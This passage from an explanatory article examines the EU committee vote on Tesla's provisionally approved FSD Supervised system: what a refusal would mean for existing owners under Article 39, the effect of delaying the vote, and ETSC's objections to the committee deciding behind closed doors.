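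This route would add at most three months. If the vote failed on 15 December, the Commission would have until mid-January to refer the draft to the appeal committee, which would have to give its opinion by mid-March.

### What refusal would mean for existing owners

If the Commission adopted a refusal, RDW would have to tell Tesla immediately that the provisional approval would end six months after the decision's date. For example, a refusal dated 15 January 2027 would end the approval on 15 July 2027. The acceptances in other countries would end at the same time, because they depend on the Dutch approval.

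Article 39 makes an exception for cars already built. Vehicles manufactured in conformity with the provisional approval before it ended may still "be placed on the market, be registered or enter into service" in any country that accepted it. The definitions in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) suggest that the exception is meant for cars still in a showroom or on a ship, so that a manufacturer doesn't have to scrap them, and not for cars already on the road. "Placing on the market" means supplying a vehicle in the EU for the first time, "entry into service" means its first use there, and registration is the official permission for that first use.

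An owner who has driven with the system since April has passed all three of those stages. The article neither allows that owner to keep using the system after the six months nor requires Tesla to switch it off. Many of these cars may not qualify for the exception anyway. Tesla built them under an ordinary approval and added FSD Supervised later through a software update, so it is doubtful that Tesla "manufactured" them in conformity with the provisional approval. Read literally, the exception also leaves out the Netherlands, which granted the approval and so never accepted it, though lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that.

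The gap probably exists because lawmakers thought of new technology as something built into a car at the factory. If a carmaker had fitted an unusual headlamp to 10,000 cars and then lost its approval, removing the lamps would be expensive, and leaving them in place might do little harm. But Tesla can disable a function in every car overnight, which makes it easier for an authority to demand removal and harder for Tesla to argue that owners should keep a system the Commission has refused to authorise.

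Tesla would most likely have to turn off at least the functions that conflict with R171. The cars would remain legal to drive, and Tesla could offer a version that complied with the rule by requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in towns and to confirm turns. Tesla counted more than 100,000 European users in October. Subscribers could cancel, but Article 39 has no provision for customers who paid for the system in advance, so any claim for a refund would have to rest on their contracts or on consumer law.

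### If the committee puts off the vote again

The committee could also discuss the case on 15 December and postpone the vote into 2027, as Faisal pointed out. Article 39 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so the provisional approval can continue as long as the case stays open.

Delay would hurt Tesla most in the large countries where it cannot yet offer the system, especially Germany and France. Either country could allow it without waiting for the EU vote by accepting the Dutch approval. Drivers in the twelve countries that already allow the system would notice no difference. Each additional country that accepts the approval would also make a later EU refusal more awkward, because more owners would lose a system they already had. Delay is therefore a smaller risk for Tesla than a vote on a draft with severe restrictions.

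A few more months would also bring evidence the committee doesn't have yet about customers' driving in a northern winter, the effect of the lower speed offset, and whether drivers' attention declines with long use. A government that is unsure about any of these points could reasonably wait until spring, as long as it asks Tesla and RDW for the relevant figures.

### Should a closed committee decide this?

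ETSC sent its open letter about the committee's closed meetings to Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industrial strategy, on 30 April, five days before the committee first discussed the system. ETSC argues that Articles 39 and 40, read together, oblige the Commission to propose new rules for every company if the committee votes to authorise one company's system, so the vote "effectively becomes a major policy decision" on assisted driving. According to electrive, ETSC has also called the committee an unelected body that could open Europe's urban and rural roads to hands-off driving "on the back of a single national approval".

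ETSC wanted the committee to vote only after public discussions had produced a consensus. It asked the Commission to hold these discussions either in the Commission's own working group on automated vehicles or in the UN task force that drafts the rules for assisted driving. In April, ETSC separately urged the Commission to postpone the vote until the questions raised by American investigators had been answered publicly.

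Ford's exemption for hands-free motorway driving gives the argument some support, because R171 now allows it for all manufacturers, although the exemption may not have caused the change. Once hundreds of thousands of cars were making turns hands-free in European towns, negotiators in Geneva would find it hard to treat whether to allow this as undecided.

But the committee's vote would not settle the general rule. Any amendment to R171 would still need a Council position and the support of other countries in Geneva, and ETSC could make its case at both stages. ETSC's demand for consensus is also hard to defend, because a qualified majority is already a high threshold and consensus would let a single participant, perhaps a rival carmaker, hold up the decision indefinitely.

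The procedure also has a sound purpose. Writing a UN rule takes years, and without an exemption no carmaker could gather evidence from customers on European roads about features that existing rules don't cover. The unelected officials who vote act for national governments, and the elected European Parliament helped write the law that gives them this task. Private meetings also let them question RDW about commercial secrets that it could not discuss in public.

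The committee's work is partly open to scrutiny. The Commission has to keep a register of agendas, drafts, summary records and voting results, and it must send the drafts to the Parliament and the Council. Either institution can object that a draft goes beyond the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft, but it may decide to change nothing. The Parliament adopted nine such objections in 2018, across all subjects. These objections can only address legality, so the Parliament cannot use them to argue that the evidence for hands-free driving in towns is insufficient.

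The Commission could meet much of ETSC's complaint without changing the law. In its 2016 report, it repeated its commitment to publish important implementing acts for four weeks of comment before a committee votes on them. If it was still preparing Tesla's draft on 2 December, a four-week comment period could not have ended by the 15th. The Commission may not regard a decision about one carmaker's system as "important", but the duty to propose new rules under Article 40 makes that hard to defend. It could publish the draft without revealing how Tesla's software works.

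Voters may also find it hard to learn how their own government voted. Committee members are entitled to have their position recorded in the minutes, but only if they ask. Germany and France announced their support, but a government that abstains on 15 December could say nothing.
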